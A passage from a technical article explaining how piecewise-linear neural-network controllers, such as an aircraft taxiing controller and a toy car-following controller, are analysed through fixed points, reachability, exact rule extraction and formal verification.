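To find such points, they write the controller and its surroundings as one piecewise-linear function that returns the next state. In a region where the next state is Cx + d, a state that stays the same must satisfy:

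(I − C)x = d

Here, I is the identity matrix. The solution must also lie inside the region, and it is stable if every eigenvalue of C has a magnitude below 1. For a system with one input and the formula 0.5x + 1, the stable point is 2, and a run that starts at 6 continues with 4, 3 and 2.5. After finding a stable point, Vincent and Schwager compute a small region of attraction around it and extend that region backward one step at a time.

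The taxiing aircraft from an earlier section has two stable points and one unstable one. It therefore settles in one of two states depending on where it starts, and at most one of them can be on the centreline with no heading error. After 51 backward steps, or about ten seconds of taxiing, the two regions of attraction consisted of 13,805 convex pieces. A single region rule would not reveal that the aircraft could settle in a second state.

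These results hold for the learned model of the camera and aircraft. If that model is wrong, the real aircraft may behave differently. Vincent and Schwager also studied a learned model of a pendulum and computed a *control invariant set*. From any state in this set, some allowed motor command keeps the pendulum inside it, but this doesn't guarantee that a particular trained controller would choose that command.

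Reachability analysis can also show that some rules never apply in operation. In the example, the closing speed never rises, so if it starts at 6 or below, the car never enters the three regions above 6. Five of the eleven rules, which cover 40% of the square, are then irrelevant to the car's behaviour. But if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly, the closing speed can rise above 6, and those rules matter again. Woods and colleagues expect many regions of real networks to lie far outside the normal operating range. They suggest marching from region to region to find the ones that matter, but marching only identifies neighbouring regions. Showing that the system can move from one to the other requires a model of its motion.

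Controllers that choose from a list of actions are particularly hard to analyse over time. Most tools track a set somewhat larger than the true set of reachable states, and Chang and colleagues note that discrete actions tend to amplify this overestimate. If the larger set crosses a boundary between two actions, the tool has to follow both, even if the real system would take only one.

### Explaining a decision and verifying a property

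Woods and colleagues write that a distilled policy "cannot be used to guarantee" the original's safety. This is right for a copy with unknown errors, although a developer who has proved a limit on the errors may be able to transfer some results. An exact rule removes the problem of the copy, but a safety argument also needs:

- rules for every state that the system can reach, not just the state that a user asked about
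- a precise statement of which actions or outcomes are unsafe
- a model of how the system moves, if safety depends on what happens later
- evidence that the deployed program takes the same actions as the mathematical function

Rounding also matters for exact trees like those of Chang and colleagues, which a developer verifies in place of the running network. Near a decision boundary, it could make the network output a different action from the tree, even though the two are mathematically equivalent.

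An explanation starts with a state and gives conditions under which the controller takes the same action, whereas verification starts with a property, such as "the car never collides", and checks it for every allowed state. Woods and colleagues say that explainable reinforcement learning aims partly to verify that a system never enters an unsafe state, whatever its input. Their "why" algorithm can't do this, because it examines only one region and has no definition of an unsafe state.

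A complete set of regions can support verification. Vincent and Schwager, for example, used one to search for "clear of conflict" advisories given when another aircraft is approaching head-on. This check concerns single decisions, so it needs no model of how the aircraft move. For the two networks that passed, the general verification tools Marabou and Reluplex took 1.7 to 2 times and more than eleven times as long as their method, respectively.

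The other two networks failed. In the regions that Vincent and Schwager found, an exact rule would correctly reproduce the network's advisory, "clear of conflict", and following it could be fatal. The rule would still help the developer, because its conditions would show how far the fault extends around the state that revealed it. A verifier that returns only a single failing state doesn't show this.

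The example controller has a similar fault. When the closing speed is 0.5, the best explanation for cruising is "because the closing speed is below 1". This explanation is exact and has no unnecessary conditions, but it also applies at a gap of 0.1, where the car rolls into the vehicle ahead. Stronger brakes wouldn't help, because the controller never applies them. A user who reads the explanation might notice the danger, and a verifier could find it before anyone drove the car if the specification also ruled out collisions at low speed.
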